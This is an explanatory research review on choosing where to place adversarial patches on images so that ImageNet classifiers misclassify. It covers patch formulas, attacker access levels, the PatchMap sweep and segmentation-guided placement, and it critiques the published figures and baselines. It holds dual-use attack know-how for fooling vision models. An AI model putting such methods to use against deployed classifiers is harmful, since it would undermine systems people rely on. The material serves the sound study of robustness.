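# Choosing where to put an adversarial patch on an image without using the classifier's gradients

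## Adversarial patches and the two choices behind them

An adversarial patch is a small, visible square of pixels that an attacker pastes onto an image to make a classifier give the wrong answer. The attacker changes only the input, not the trained model. The attacker has to choose what the square contains and where to put it, and researchers have mostly studied the first choice. Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, call location "equally critical".

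An image classifier takes in a grid of pixel values and returns a score for each class. ImageNet, the photograph collection used in most patch experiments, has 1,000 classes, so a classifier trained on it returns 1,000 scores, which are probabilities that add up to one. The class with the highest score is the model's prediction. To cause an error, an attacker only needs to make some other class score higher than the correct one, which may take only a small change in the scores if the two were already close.

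The best-known attacks on classifiers change an image too slightly for a person to notice. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed every pixel of a photograph this way. They decided whether to raise or lower each pixel value by using the gradient of the model's error, which measures how fast the error rises as that value rises. Changing the values by the smallest difference that an 8-bit image can store was enough to change the answer of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier. They attribute this to the many tiny changes adding up, since all of them push the output in the same direction.

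An adversarial patch leaves most of the image untouched but can set the pixels it covers to any value. A 50 × 50 pixel patch on a 224 × 224 image, a common experimental size, covers about 5% of the picture. Unlike with a perturbation spread over the whole image, the attacker must also choose where to put the patch.

### The formula

Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, write the patched image as

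x' = (1 - m) * x + m * d

where x is the original image, x' the patched one, d an array of the same size that holds the patch content, and m a mask of zeros and ones. The multiplication runs pixel by pixel. Where m is 0, the original pixel survives; where m is 1, the original drops out and the pixel from d replaces it. Nothing blends. The mask fixes the position (and the size and shape), d fixes the content, and the attacker can set either one while holding the other still.

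Choosing a patch's content and choosing its position are different kinds of problem. The content of a 50 × 50 patch consists of 7,500 numbers, three colour values for each of 2,500 pixels, and each can vary smoothly, so a gradient shows how to adjust them. The position comes from a finite list, since a 50 × 50 square fits into a 224 × 224 image in 175 × 175 = 30,625 ways. Even a one-pixel move is a discrete jump, and the gradient with respect to the pixel values does not directly describe its effect. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) give this discreteness as a reason to use random search for the position in *Sparse-RS*, an attack that changes few pixels but changes them a lot.

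Rao and colleagues' attack updates both the patch's content and its position in each round. It first adjusts the content with a gradient step. Then it tries moving the patch two pixels up, down, left and right, and keeps the move that most increases the loss, a number that grows as the probability of the correct class shrinks. Testing these moves only requires running the model, not computing gradients. The attack therefore uses gradient descent only for the content, although Kimhi and colleagues describe it as gradient descent on both variables.

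The best position for a patch can depend on its content. If an attacker has tuned the content for the top left corner, that corner may well be its best position, while different content on the same image could work best elsewhere. Attackers also differ in which positions they allow. Rao and colleagues, working with 32 × 32 pixel images, kept the patch out of the central 10 × 10 region so that it would not hide the object. Other attackers deliberately put the patch on the object, and some of their successes may then come simply from hiding it.

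### A patch for any image

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, dealt with position by not choosing one. They wanted a sticker that would work wherever it landed, on any scene, and would make the classifier report a class picked in advance, such as "toaster". Their training procedure pastes the current patch onto a random image, at a random location, scale and rotation, and runs the classifier. It then computes how each patch pixel affects the log-probability of "toaster" and changes the pixels to raise it. Over many repetitions this maximises an average:

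p̂ = argmax over p of E[ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

Here A applies a transformation t (a rotation or a change of scale) to the patch p and pastes it onto image x at location l, ŷ is the target class, and E is the average over random images, locations and transformations.

The patch also worked when printed as a sticker. The classifier VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence, but labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence when the sticker was on the table. A picture of a real toaster, pasted in as a control, did much worse, so the patch's effect didn't come only from looking like a toaster. Brown and colleagues suggest that the patch works because each photograph gets one label even if it contains several things. In their account, a network learns to pick out the most salient thing, and the patch is more salient than any real object. For each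 patch size, they measured success on 400 random images with the patch at random locations, so their curves average over positions and don't show how much an attacker would gain by choosing the location well.

Their patch is universal, with the same content intended for every image. An attacker can instead optimise an image-specific patch for a single image. This patch is stronger because it only has to work against one background, but the attacker needs the image beforehand. A universal patch is convenient for studying placement because its content is fixed before the attacker sees the image, so any difference between two positions on that image comes from position alone.

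Brown and colleagues' attack is also targeted, meaning that it succeeds only if the model outputs the class the attacker picked. An untargeted attack is easier because any wrong class counts as a success. Croce and colleagues, for example, used 20 × 20 pixels for untargeted image-specific patches, and 40 × 40 pixels with five times as many tries for targeted ones. An experimenter can also make a patch for a target class and then count every misclassification as a success, as Kimhi and colleagues do.

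### What the attacker can see

How an attacker can choose a patch's position depends on what information they can get about the model. In its terminology of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) separates white-box attackers, who know the whole system, from black-box attackers, who know little or nothing about it and may at most submit inputs. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, divide attacks more finely, by whether they need gradients, scores, only the final decision, or a substitute model. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack*, divide patch attacks in much the same way.

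An attacker with white-box access can read the model's weights and compute its gradients. The attacker can therefore use any placement method, from gradient maps of the image to the trial moves of Rao and colleagues.

With score access, the attacker submits images, called queries, and sees the class scores for each. The attacker can place the patch, check whether the score of the correct class fell, and keep or reject the position. Even a failed attempt is informative, since a drop in that score from 0.9 to 0.6 marks a promising area. Chen and colleagues list several searches of this kind: random sampling of positions for single-colour rectangles, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search that places a watermark, and the random search of Croce and colleagues. Some score-based attacks also use many queries to estimate the gradient numerically, without having access to the actual gradient.

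An attacker with label-only access sees just the predicted class and cannot tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by starting from an attack that already works. They take a second image that the model assigns to the target class, paste a rectangle of it onto the first, and search for the smallest rectangle that still produces the target class. Two corner points, or four integers, define each candidate rectangle, and an evolutionary algorithm recombines and mutates a population of candidates. It uses the label to check that the attack still works and the rectangle's area to measure progress.

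An attacker who cannot query the attacked model must choose the patch's position without it. The position can be random or fixed in advance. In segmentation-guided placement, it comes from a network that outlines objects. It can also come from a saliency map, which scores how much each region of the image contributes to a classifier's decision. The attacker computes this map on a surrogate model that they fully control. None of these methods gives any feedback, so the attacker learns whether the position was good only when the attack is over.

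Anyone who can see the classifier's scores can also see its predicted label, and anyone with the weights can compute both, so a method designed for less access can also be used with more.

### Where the content comes from

"Gradient-free" in this literature often describes only how the patch is placed. Even when placement takes little compute, making the patch may have taken thousands of gradient steps on surrogate models.

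The clearest case is ImageNet-Patch, a public set of ten ready-made patches. Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) built it in *ImageNet-Patch* so that others could test a classifier without running their own optimisation. (Kimhi and colleagues, who reuse the set, credit it to other authors.) Each patch measures 50 × 50 pixels and has its own target class, such as "plate", "electric guitar" or "typewriter keyboard". Pintor and colleagues made all ten by gradient descent on three surrogates at once, the ImageNet classifiers AlexNet, ResNet18 and SqueezeNet, with 20 training images and 5,000 passes for each patch. Like Brown and colleagues, they rotated and shifted the patch at random during training. They limited the shift to 68 pixels from the centre of the image along each axis, to keep the patch away from the edges. The patches were therefore not trained at the outermost positions, which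 matters when someone later tries them across the whole image.

The choice of surrogates affects the results. ResNet18 and GoogLeNet both classify 69.7% of Pintor and colleagues' clean test images correctly. With the patches applied, accuracy falls to 28.9% for ResNet18, which was a surrogate, and to 46.9% for GoogLeNet, which was not used in the optimisation. Other differences between the architectures may also contribute to this gap, but one would expect the attack to work better on the surrogates.

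Kimhi and colleagues studied only where to put these patches. Their segmentation-guided placement needs "no gradients or queries to the attacked model". This is true of the position, but the patches' content was still made using the gradients of three other networks, called surrogates. One of the five classifiers they attack is a ResNet-18, the same architecture as one of the surrogates, so their results for it are a poor guide to how well the attack would work against an unfamiliar model.

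Some attacks use no gradients to choose either the patch's content or its position. Croce and colleagues search for both using only the classifier's scores, with no surrogate model, and Chen and colleagues cut their rectangles from ordinary images. Both attacks need more queries as a result.

### Counting successes

Two measures recur in the experiments, and they give different numbers for the same attack. Suppose a model correctly classifies 800 of 1,000 test images without a patch, and adding a patch makes it misclassify 320 of those 800. The attack success rate is the share of the originally correct images that become errors, here 320 out of 800, or 40%. The robust test error is the share of all images that the model gets wrong either before or after the attack, here 200 + 320 out of 1,000, or 52%. If e is the error without a patch and s is the attack success rate, the robust test error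 is e + (1 - e) × s.

If a classifier already misclassifies 20% of images, a patch with no effect would have an attack success rate of 0% and a robust test error of 20%. A high robust test error can therefore result from a weak classifier or a strong attack. Kimhi and colleagues report the attack success rate, while Rao and colleagues report the robust test error. In their main results, Rao and colleagues also restart the attack 33 times on each image and count an error if any attempt succeeds, which gives a higher figure than a single attempt would.

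Pintor and colleagues use "success rate" in yet another sense, to mean the share of images that the model assigns to the patch's target class. On GoogLeNet that share is 9.0%. But accuracy fell from 69.7% to 46.9%, so the model misclassified at least 32.7% of the images it had previously classified correctly. The attack success rate as defined here is therefore more than three times the 9.0% they report.

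Some of the attacked models have had adversarial training, in which the developer generates attacked images throughout training and teaches the model their correct labels. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) formulates this as minimising the worst loss an attacker can cause within a set of allowed changes. The developer has to choose that set beforehand, so training a model against faint perturbations doesn't guarantee that it will resist a patch.

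## How much the position changes the result

A patch can cause an error by covering evidence for the true class, such as a dog's head, or by adding a pattern that the classifier strongly associates with another class. Covering depends on position, since a patch on empty sky hides nothing useful, but an added pattern could in principle work almost anywhere. How much an attacker gains from a good position therefore depends partly on which effect contributes more to the error.

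### Patches that stay off the object

Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, tried to fool a classifier without covering the main object. They attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that takes 299 × 299 pixel images, with patches of 42 × 42 pixels, about 2% of the picture. They put the patches near the corners, where the object is least likely to be. Using white-box access, they made the patch content with gradient steps that raised the score of a chosen target class and lowered the score of whichever class currently scored highest.

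Karmon and colleagues first made each patch for one image and one position. They let the patch's pixel values go beyond the valid range, so no ordinary image file could contain these patches. In about 100 trials, 98% of the patches changed the predicted class. Moving a patch by a single pixel brought the original class back with high confidence.

They then made universal patches for 14 target classes, using a random image and a random position at every training step. With the patches restricted to valid pixel values, they pasted each one into the bottom right corner of 100 new images. The model misclassified 78.9% of the patched images and assigned 74.1% to the target class. About 94% of the errors were therefore in the attacker's chosen class, one of 1,000. Covering a corner of a photograph could hardly have that effect, so this is good evidence that a patch can succeed solely through what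 it adds to the image.

Karmon and colleagues also moved their universal patches across the test images two pixels at a time. On average, the model no longer predicted the original class at 97% of positions, and it gave the target class a probability of at least 0.9 at 83%. Position hardly mattered, but they report this sweep only for patches with out-of-range pixel values, which are much stronger than anything an attacker could print.

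The same experiments cast doubt on Brown and colleagues' explanation for why their toaster sticker works, which is that the patch is more salient to the network than any real object. Karmon and colleagues took the misclassified images and used gradients to find which pixels would have to change to restore the correct class. If the patch dominated the decision, most of the change should fall inside it. For patches with valid pixel values, the 42 × 42 square with the largest total change overlapped the patch in only 5.4% of cases. This suggests that a patch can control the output without standing out on a gradient map. It doesn't disprove the salience explanation, because a gradient shows which small changes would alter the output, not what produced it.

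### Squares without adversarial content

Covering part of an image can also be enough to change the classifier's answer, if the covered area is large. In *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023) worked on a defence that blanks out two squares of an image at a time and checks whether the answer changes. The defence can guarantee an image only if the classifier gets it right under every pair of blank squares. With 100 × 100 pixel squares on 224 × 224 images, a classifier they trained on the most damaging pairs passed this test for 57.7% of ImageNet images. It got the other 42.3% wrong under at least one pair of squares, although it would have got some of these wrong with nothing covered.

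Those two squares each have four times the area of a 50 × 50 patch. Smaller damage has much less effect. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) divided images into 196 squares of 16 × 16 pixels and applied ordinary corruptions, such as noise or blur, to some of them at random. With 32 squares (about 16% of the image) corrupted at the highest severity, a ResNet-50 misclassified only 3.7% of the images it had previously got right. A single square with content optimised against the model caused it to misclassify 30.6%.

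These are averages over random positions, and a small square may do far more harm when it covers a distinctive detail. *Robustness Out of the Box* (2020) describes cases in which a patch over a salient part of a traffic sign makes a model mistake the sign for a similar one. Measuring how much such details matter requires trying many positions on each image.

### The PatchMap sweep

Kimhi and colleagues varied the patch's position while keeping its content fixed. Their dataset, PatchMap, uses two of the ready-made square patches from ImageNet-Patch, "plate" and "electric guitar", at 50 × 50, 25 × 25 and 10 × 10 pixels. They pasted each patch at every second pixel, horizontally and vertically, ran a standard ResNet-50 on each patched image, and recorded the predicted class and confidence.

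The journal version lists 2,000 images × 2 patches × 3 sizes × 12,544 positions, or 150.5 million placements. Other passages in the same article, like the earlier preprint by Kimhi and colleagues, describe 50,000 images and all ten patches, which would make about 19 billion placements. According to these passages, batching and discarding positions where the patch would stick out of the frame reduced the number to 110 million, but most positions fit, so these steps can't account for the difference.

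The smaller design matches the numbers much better. 12,544 is the number of points on a 112 × 112 grid, but a 50-pixel patch fits inside the image at only 88 × 88 of them, a 25-pixel patch at 100 × 100 and a 10-pixel patch at 108 × 108. With 2,000 images and two patches at each of these three sizes, that makes about 118 million placements.

In the published reviews, one referee called the project "a brute-force evaluation of existing patches". Kimhi and colleagues replied that keeping each patch's content fixed isolates the effect of placement, and that others can use the stored results to compare a new placement method with the best position without repeating the sweep.

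### Three measures of position

The first measure is the attack success rate at a single position (k, l):

S(k, l) = (1/N) × Σᵢ [ŷᵢ(k, l) ≠ yᵢ]

Here N is the number of images that the model classifies correctly without a patch, yᵢ is the correct class of image i, and ŷᵢ(k, l) is the prediction with the patch at (k, l). The bracket equals 1 when the prediction differs from the correct class and 0 when they match. Computing S for every position gives a heat map of how often a patch at each position causes an error across these images. The map gives little information about a particular photograph, because the object may be somewhere unusual.

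The second measure starts from the image. Let fᵢ be the share of positions at which the patch makes the model misclassify image i. Then

S_q = (1/N) × Σᵢ [fᵢ > q]

is the share of images that the patch fools at more than a fraction q of positions. With q = 0.5, it counts images that the model gets wrong at more than half of the positions. With q = 0, a single damaging position is enough, so S₀ is the best-position success rate. The area under the whole curve, from q = 0 to q = 1, equals the average of fᵢ, which is the success an attacker should expect from a random position. (Kimhi and colleagues' formula divides by all 12,544 grid points, including those where the patch doesn't fit, so their values of q are not exactly shares of usable positions.)

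The third measure is the largest confidence drop:

Dᵢ = max over (k, l) of [pᵢ - pᵢ(k, l)]

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives the correct class without a patch and pᵢ(k, l) is the same probability with the patch at (k, l). It also registers damage that falls short of changing the prediction.

### Success at the best position

The table gives Kimhi and colleagues' results for ResNet-50, with "plate" first and "electric guitar" second in each cell. The random-position figures come from their separate experiment on the same classifier, and that experiment did not include the smallest size.

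| Patch size (pixels) | Share of image | Success at a random position | Best-position success rate | Average largest confidence drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 × 50 | 4.98% | 0.39 / 0.32 | 0.84 / 0.94 | 0.62 / 0.71 |
| 25 × 25 | 1.25% | 0.19 / 0.19 | 0.79 / 0.82 | 0.60 / 0.62 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.20% | not reported | 0.69 / 0.71 | 0.45 / 0.48 |

At 50 × 50 pixels, moving the patch from a random position to the best one more than doubles the success rate of the plate patch and nearly triples that of the guitar patch. At 25 × 25 pixels, both rates rise about fourfold. Shrinking the patch from 50 to 25 pixels roughly halves the success rate at a random position, but lowers it by only 5 to 12 percentage points at the best one.

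The 10 × 10 patch covers 100 of the image's 50,176 pixels, or about 0.2%, not the roughly 2% that Kimhi and colleagues report. This makes the result in the bottom row more striking, since changing about one pixel in 500 caused an error on about 70% of images.

Which patch works better also depends on the position. "Plate" does better at a random position and "guitar" at the best one. On the curves of S_q, "plate" is ahead over the worst 60% of positions and "guitar" over the best 40%. An attacker who cannot control where the patch lands should therefore prefer "plate", and one who can find a good position should prefer "guitar".

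*Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) gives some evidence that placement matters, though for a different kind of patch. It uses a generative network to make realistic-looking patches, and reports that optimising their position significantly improved the attack.

### How far to trust the best-position figures

Trying more positions can only raise the best-position success rate, because an extra position can turn a failure into a success but never the reverse. Suppose that each of the 11,664 usable positions for a 10 × 10 patch had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an error. The best-position success rate would then be 1 - 0.9999^11,664, or about 69%, which is what the plate patch achieved. Neighbouring positions are not actually independent, so the true chances must be distributed differently, but a high best-position rate is compatible with an attack that almost always fails. An attacker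 who gets one attempt and no feedback can't count on a success rate close to 69%. The comparison across sizes also slightly favours small patches because they fit in more places.

The choice of patches also raises the figures. Kimhi and colleagues ran a pilot with all ten patches at every pixel and kept the two with the highest best-position success. The other eight scored between 0.76 and 0.83, so 0.84 and 0.94 describe the strongest of the set. The article says that the pilot used 50 images, but scores from 50 images can only differ in steps of 0.02, and different patches scored 0.82, 0.83 and 0.84. The pilot's scores for the two chosen patches are also identical to the main results. The pilot table may therefore come from a larger sample, perhaps the main one.

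One of the confidence figures also looks doubtful. For the 50 × 50 plate patch on ResNet-50, the drop in confidence at the worst position averages 0.62. But Kimhi and colleagues report an average drop of 0.63 for the same patch, size and classifier at a random position, in a separate comparison of placement methods. A random position can't do more damage than the worst one on the same images. The two experiments may have used different images or computed the drop differently, but 0.62 is not a safe upper limit.

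Kimhi and colleagues did not repeat the sweep with a plain grey square, which is the larger gap in the design. Errors caused by the grey square would have measured the effect of covering part of the image, and any further errors caused by the patch would have measured the effect of adding its pattern. Without this control, if a patch over a dog's head causes errors, the reason could be that the classifier relies on the head or that the pattern works especially well there. Kimhi and colleagues suggest that both happen, and that in some areas a patch on the object is no more damaging than one beside it, because the patch acts as a new object in the scene.

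Results on other classifiers also don't show whether the patches cause errors by covering part of the image or by adding evidence for other classes. When Pintor and colleagues applied the ten patches to MobileNet, a network they had not used to make them, accuracy fell from 73.7% to 54.1%, but the model chose the patch's target class for only 1.7% of images. Most of the new errors therefore went to other classes, which might be an effect of covering. However, the target class was among the model's ten highest scores for 14.1% of images, so the patches were adding some evidence for it, and they may have added evidence for unrelated classes as well. Random patches, tested as a control, did less harm than the optimised ones, but Pintor and colleagues did not compare the two at each position.

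PatchMap stores the predicted class at every position, so part of the question could be answered without new runs. A map of the errors where the classifier predicts "plate" or "electric guitar" would show where adding the intended evidence works, but the remaining errors would still be ambiguous.

### The centre of the image and the token grid

Position can also matter because of how a network is built. ResNets are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image and combine the results over many layers. Gu and colleagues attacked them with 16 × 16 patches, using white-box access to optimise the content for each position, and found that the attack succeeded most often near the centre. ImageNet photographs usually have the object in the middle, so a central patch may have worked better because it covered the object. They repeated the test on images with the object in a corner,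 and the centre was still the most damaging position. They suggest this is because central pixels influence more of the network's units than pixels near the edge.

A vision transformer instead cuts the image into a fixed grid of squares, usually 16 × 16 pixels each, and turns every square into a list of numbers called a token. A 224 × 224 image gives 14 × 14 = 196 tokens. The network then repeatedly updates each token using a weighted mix of all the others, a process called attention. Gu and colleagues compared DeiT, a family of vision transformers, with ResNets of similar size trained the same way. A patch covering exactly one square fooled DeiT-small on 61.5% of images, against 30.6% for ResNet-50. On DeiT, the patch also worked about equally well wherever it was placed, even on photographs with a central object.

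The transformer was much more sensitive to small shifts. Gu and colleagues optimised a patch for one token and then moved it without changing its content. On DeiT-tiny, the patch fooled the model on about 2.5% of images when moved by one pixel and about 29% when moved by 16 pixels, the width of one token. On DeiT-small the figures were 0.3% and 8.4%. After a 16-pixel move the patch again fills a single token, but after a one-pixel move it is split between two. On the ResNets, the patch succeeded on less than 1% of images after either move.

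Later experiments show that aligning a patch with the grid matters mainly when its content was made for one exact spot. When Gu and colleagues put a 16 × 16 patch at random positions, ignoring the grid, its success on DeiT-small fell only from 61.5% to 47.9%. Only 196 of the 43,681 possible positions line up with the grid, so the patch would have failed at almost every random position if alignment were essential.

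Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, compared patches that each covered one token with patches centred on the corner where four tokens meet. They optimised the patch content briefly at every position, then continued with the most promising fifth of the positions. On DeiT-small, the aligned patches reached a higher loss on average, but both kinds reduced accuracy to 0%. On XCiT-S, a transformer with some convolutional layers, the unaligned patches were slightly more effective, leaving 4.9% accuracy compared with 6.7% for the aligned ones. These accuracies are lower than Gu and colleagues' partly because Croce and Hein count an image as misclassified if the attack works at any position.

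An attacker can also train the patch's content to work despite misalignment, but this takes a larger patch. In *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers*, Shao (2023) trained a small network to generate universal patches and pasted them at random positions throughout. The transformer ViT-B/16 assigned the target class to 6.7% of images with a 48 × 48 patch, 69.6% with a 64 × 64 patch and 97.1% with an 80 × 80 patch. On Swin, a transformer that compares tokens within shifting local windows, the 48 × 48 patch succeeded on 59.5% of images.

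*Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that patches made for convolutional networks had success rates from 40% to over 99% on transformers, depending on how the transformer had been pre-trained. An attacker who places a finished patch by looking only at the object will usually not align it with the transformer's token grid, so the patch must still work when misaligned. The ImageNet-Patch squares tolerate some misalignment because Pintor and colleagues shifted them at random during training, but all three of their surrogates were convolutional networks.

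## Placing the patch with a segmentation mask

An attacker who cannot query the classifier can still use the image itself to choose a position. One guess is that a patch does the most damage on top of the object, where it hides information the classifier uses. To place patches this way on thousands of images, the attacker needs a program that finds the object. Kimhi and colleagues use a segmentation network, arguing that such networks already highlight the pixels that matter most for recognising objects.

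### From pixel probabilities to a position

A semantic segmentation network returns a set of scores for every pixel, rather than one set for the whole image as a classifier does. Kimhi and colleagues chose DeepLab-v3+, trained on PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of photographs with hand-drawn outlines of 20 kinds of object, such as people, dogs and chairs. For each pixel, the network gives a probability for each kind of object and one for "background", which covers everything else, including guitars and volcanoes. These 21 probabilities add up to one.

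The method has four steps:

1. Run the segmentation network once on the clean image.
2. At every pixel, compute S = 1 - b, where b is the probability of background.
3. Slide a window the size of the patch over the image and add up the values of S inside it.
4. Paste the patch where this sum is largest.

S is the sum of a pixel's probabilities for all 20 kinds of object, so it can be high even when the network can't distinguish between them. A pixel with probabilities of 0.50 for dog, 0.45 for cat and 0.05 for background has S = 0.95, which is higher than the 0.90 for a pixel with 0.90 for dog and 0.10 for background. S also doesn't depend on the image's correct class, so the patch can be placed on a person standing beside a bottle even if the label is "bottle".

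Adding up every window from scratch would be wasteful. For a 50 × 50 patch there are 30,625 windows of 2,500 values each, which makes about 77 million additions. A summed-area table avoids most of them. Its entry I(r, c) is the sum of S over all pixels in rows 1 to r and columns 1 to c, and one pass over the image fills it in:

I(r, c) = S(r, c) + I(r-1, c) + I(r, c-1) - I(r-1, c-1)

Entries outside the image count as zero. The sum over a window from row r₁ to r₂ and from column c₁ to c₂ is then

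I(r₂, c₂) - I(r₁-1, c₂) - I(r₂, c₁-1) + I(r₁-1, c₁-1)

The two subtractions remove everything above the window and everything to its left. They remove the area where these two regions overlap twice, so the last term adds it back. Each position now takes three operations whatever the patch size, and the whole search takes about 240,000.

### A worked example

This example uses a 4 × 4 pixel image and a 2 × 2 pixel patch. The table shows invented values of S and the summed-area table computed from them.

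| Row | S, columns 1 to 4 | I, columns 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.1, 0.6, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.1, 0.8, 1.8, 2.1 |
| 3 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.2, 1.6, 3.5, 4.6 |
| 4 | 0.0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.2, 1.8, 4.1, 5.5 |

The patch fits in nine positions. When its top edge is in row 1, the sums from left to right are 0.8, 1.7 and 1.3. In row 2 they are 1.5, 3.1 and 2.9, and in row 3 they are 1.0, 2.2 and 2.4. The largest sum is 3.1, so the patch goes over rows 2 and 3 and columns 2 and 3. The summed-area table gives the same sum from four entries: 3.5 - 0.2 - 0.2 + 0.0 = 3.1.

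Moving the patch one column to the right gives a sum of 2.9. The patch might well do more damage there, but we can't tell from the sum, which is calculated without using the attacked model.

### What the attacker needs

The attacker needs the image in advance and a segmentation network, which anyone can download. Placing the patch takes no queries to the attacked model, no weights or gradients from it, and no surrogate classifier, although making the patch's content still took gradients. The position depends on the image and the patch's size, but not on the patch's pattern or the attacked model, so Kimhi and colleagues compute one position per image and use it against every classifier.

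The main extra computation is running the segmentation network. In their replies to the journal's referees, Kimhi and colleagues estimate that it adds about 40% to the total runtime, compared with 1,000% to 100,000% for attacks that optimise the position step by step. These figures are rough and not supported by a table of timings.

One referee objected that picking the position with the largest summed confidence was basic and not new, and pointed to earlier methods that use attention maps. Kimhi and colleagues answered that those methods need either the attacked model's weights or training against a particular model. This difference in access is the method's main contribution, since the idea of putting a patch on the object is older.

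### Results on standard models

Kimhi and colleagues compared the method with two simpler rules. Random placement draws the patch's position uniformly, and fixed placement uses the best of four preset offsets from the centre of the image. Four of the five classifiers are ordinary ImageNet networks. The fifth, CLIP, was trained to match pictures with captions and classifies an image by finding the class description that fits it best. Each cell below gives the attack success rates in per cent for random, fixed and segmentation-guided placement, in that order.

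| Classifier | Plate, 50 px | Plate, 25 px | Guitar, 50 px | Guitar, 25 px | Typewriter, 50 px | Typewriter, 25 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 39 / 32 / 46 | 19 / 15 / 21 | 32 / 27 / 36 | 19 / 16 / 22 | 33 / 28 / 37 | 18 / 15 / 20 |
| ResNet-18 | 57 / 46 / 63 | 22 / 25 / 29 | 44 / 37 / 49 | 25 / 22 / 28 | 43 / 37 / 48 | 23 / 19 / 25 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 48 / 41 / 55 | 35 / 32 / 37 | 48 / 42 / 52 | 33 / 31 / 36 | 47 / 42 / 52 | 33 / 31 / 35 |
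| EfficientNet-B1 | 38 / 34 / 42 | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| CLIP | 44 / 43 / 47 | 37 / 35 / 43 | 39 / 30 / 43 | 37 / 32 / 41 | 38 / 31 / 41 | 35 / 28 / 39 |

Guided placement has the highest rate in all 25 comparisons. It beats random placement by 2 to 7 percentage points (4 on average) and fixed placement by 4 to 17 points (almost 9 on average).

Kimhi and colleagues don't report error margins for these rates or the number of images used to calculate them. If they used 2,000 images, as in the PatchMap sweep, and a classifier got 1,500 of them right, a success rate of 20% would have a standard error of about one percentage point, so a 2-point lead could be chance. With all 50,000 validation images, a lead of that size would be very unlikely to be chance. The lead goes the same way in all 25 comparisons, which makes chance an unlikely explanation overall,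 although the comparisons reuse the same positions and so are far from independent.

Guided placement improves on random placement by much less than the best position would. With the 50-pixel plate patch on ResNet-50, it closes about a sixth of the gap between the rate for random placement and the 84% rate for the best position. With the guitar patch, it gains 4 points out of a possible 62.

Unlike the other classifiers, CLIP is fooled about as often by a guided 25-pixel patch as by a randomly placed 50-pixel patch, which has four times the area: 43% against 44% for "plate", 41% against 39% for "guitar" and 39% against 38% for "typewriter keyboard". On ResNet-50, the rates for "plate" are 21% and 39%. The difference is mostly because patch size has unusually little effect on CLIP. Even at random positions, using the smaller patch lowers the attack's success rate by only 2 to 7 points, and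 guided placement makes up for that drop.

On ResNet-50, the 50-pixel plate patch lowers the probability of the correct class by an average of 0.63 with random placement, 0.52 with fixed placement and 0.69 with guided placement. The placements rank in the same order by success rate, but the random and guided drops both exceed the sweep's supposed maximum.

### The claim of 8 to 13 points

Kimhi and colleagues report that, on average across the four ImageNet architectures, guided placement beats random placement by 8 percentage points and fixed placement by 13.

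Only the second number agrees with their table. For the 50-pixel plate patch, the gains over fixed placement on the four networks are 14, 17, 14 and 8 points, which average 13. The gains over random placement are 7, 6, 7 and 4 points, which average 6. The table has no 8-point gain over random placement for any patch, size or model. The earlier preprint by Kimhi and colleagues has slightly different figures for EfficientNet-B1, which raise the average gain over random placement to 6.5.

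Kimhi and colleagues report a larger gain once in the text. With a 10-pixel patch on ResNet-18, they give 27% for guided placement, 9 points above random placement (18%) and 13 above fixed placement (14%). They don't name the patch, and the sizes they list for the accompanying graphs are 5, 15, 25 and 50 pixels, not 10.

The journal version also gives an average improvement for each block of the table, ranging from 2.4 to 5.8 points. The 5.8 figure, for the 50-pixel typewriter patch, is wrong. The five gains over random placement for that patch (one of them on an adversarially trained model) are 4, 5, 5, 5 and 3 points. They average 4.4, and since the largest is 5, no average of them could be 5.8. A fair summary would be a gain of about 6 points over random placement for the most favourable patch and size, and about 4 points across all the standard models and patches.

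### Two weak baselines

The 13-point gain over fixed placement mostly reflects how poor the fixed position is. Fixed placement does worse than random placement in 24 of the 25 comparisons. The exception is ResNet-18 with the 25-pixel plate patch. Random placement scores the average over all positions, so a fixed position that scores lower is worse than average.

This is strange for a rule that takes the best of four offsets. If Kimhi and colleagues had tried all four on each image and counted a success whenever one worked, the rule would almost certainly have beaten a single random try, though it would also have needed queries. They probably picked one offset for the whole set of images, and all four must lie in unhelpful places, perhaps towards the edges. They don't give the offsets, so readers can't check this from the article.

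The obvious baseline, a patch in the exact centre of the image, is missing. Gu and colleagues found that ResNets are most vulnerable at the centre, and placing a patch there needs no segmentation network. If a central patch did as well as the guided one, the segmentation would add nothing beyond what photographers' habit of centring the subject already provides.

The way the patches were trained is another reason to run this test. Pintor and colleagues kept them within 68 pixels of the centre during training, but a 50-pixel patch can sit up to 87 pixels away, so about 39% of random positions lie outside the training range. If the plate patch fooled ResNet-50 on 46% of images inside that range and 28% outside it, random placement would score 39%, the reported figure, and avoiding the margins would score 46%, the same as guided placement. These two rates are invented, but 28% is not far below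 the 32% that fixed placement scored. The stored PatchMap results for ResNet-50 would show whether avoiding the margins explains the gain from guided placement, since they cover both the central positions and the margins.

A referee called the two baselines weak and asked for comparisons with saliency maps and with attacks that optimise the position. Kimhi and colleagues replied that a method without optimisation "should not be compared to optimization based methods". This is partly fair, because an attacker with less access can't use those methods, but it doesn't justify leaving out the centred patch, which needs even less than segmentation does.

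### ResNet-18 and the patches made on it

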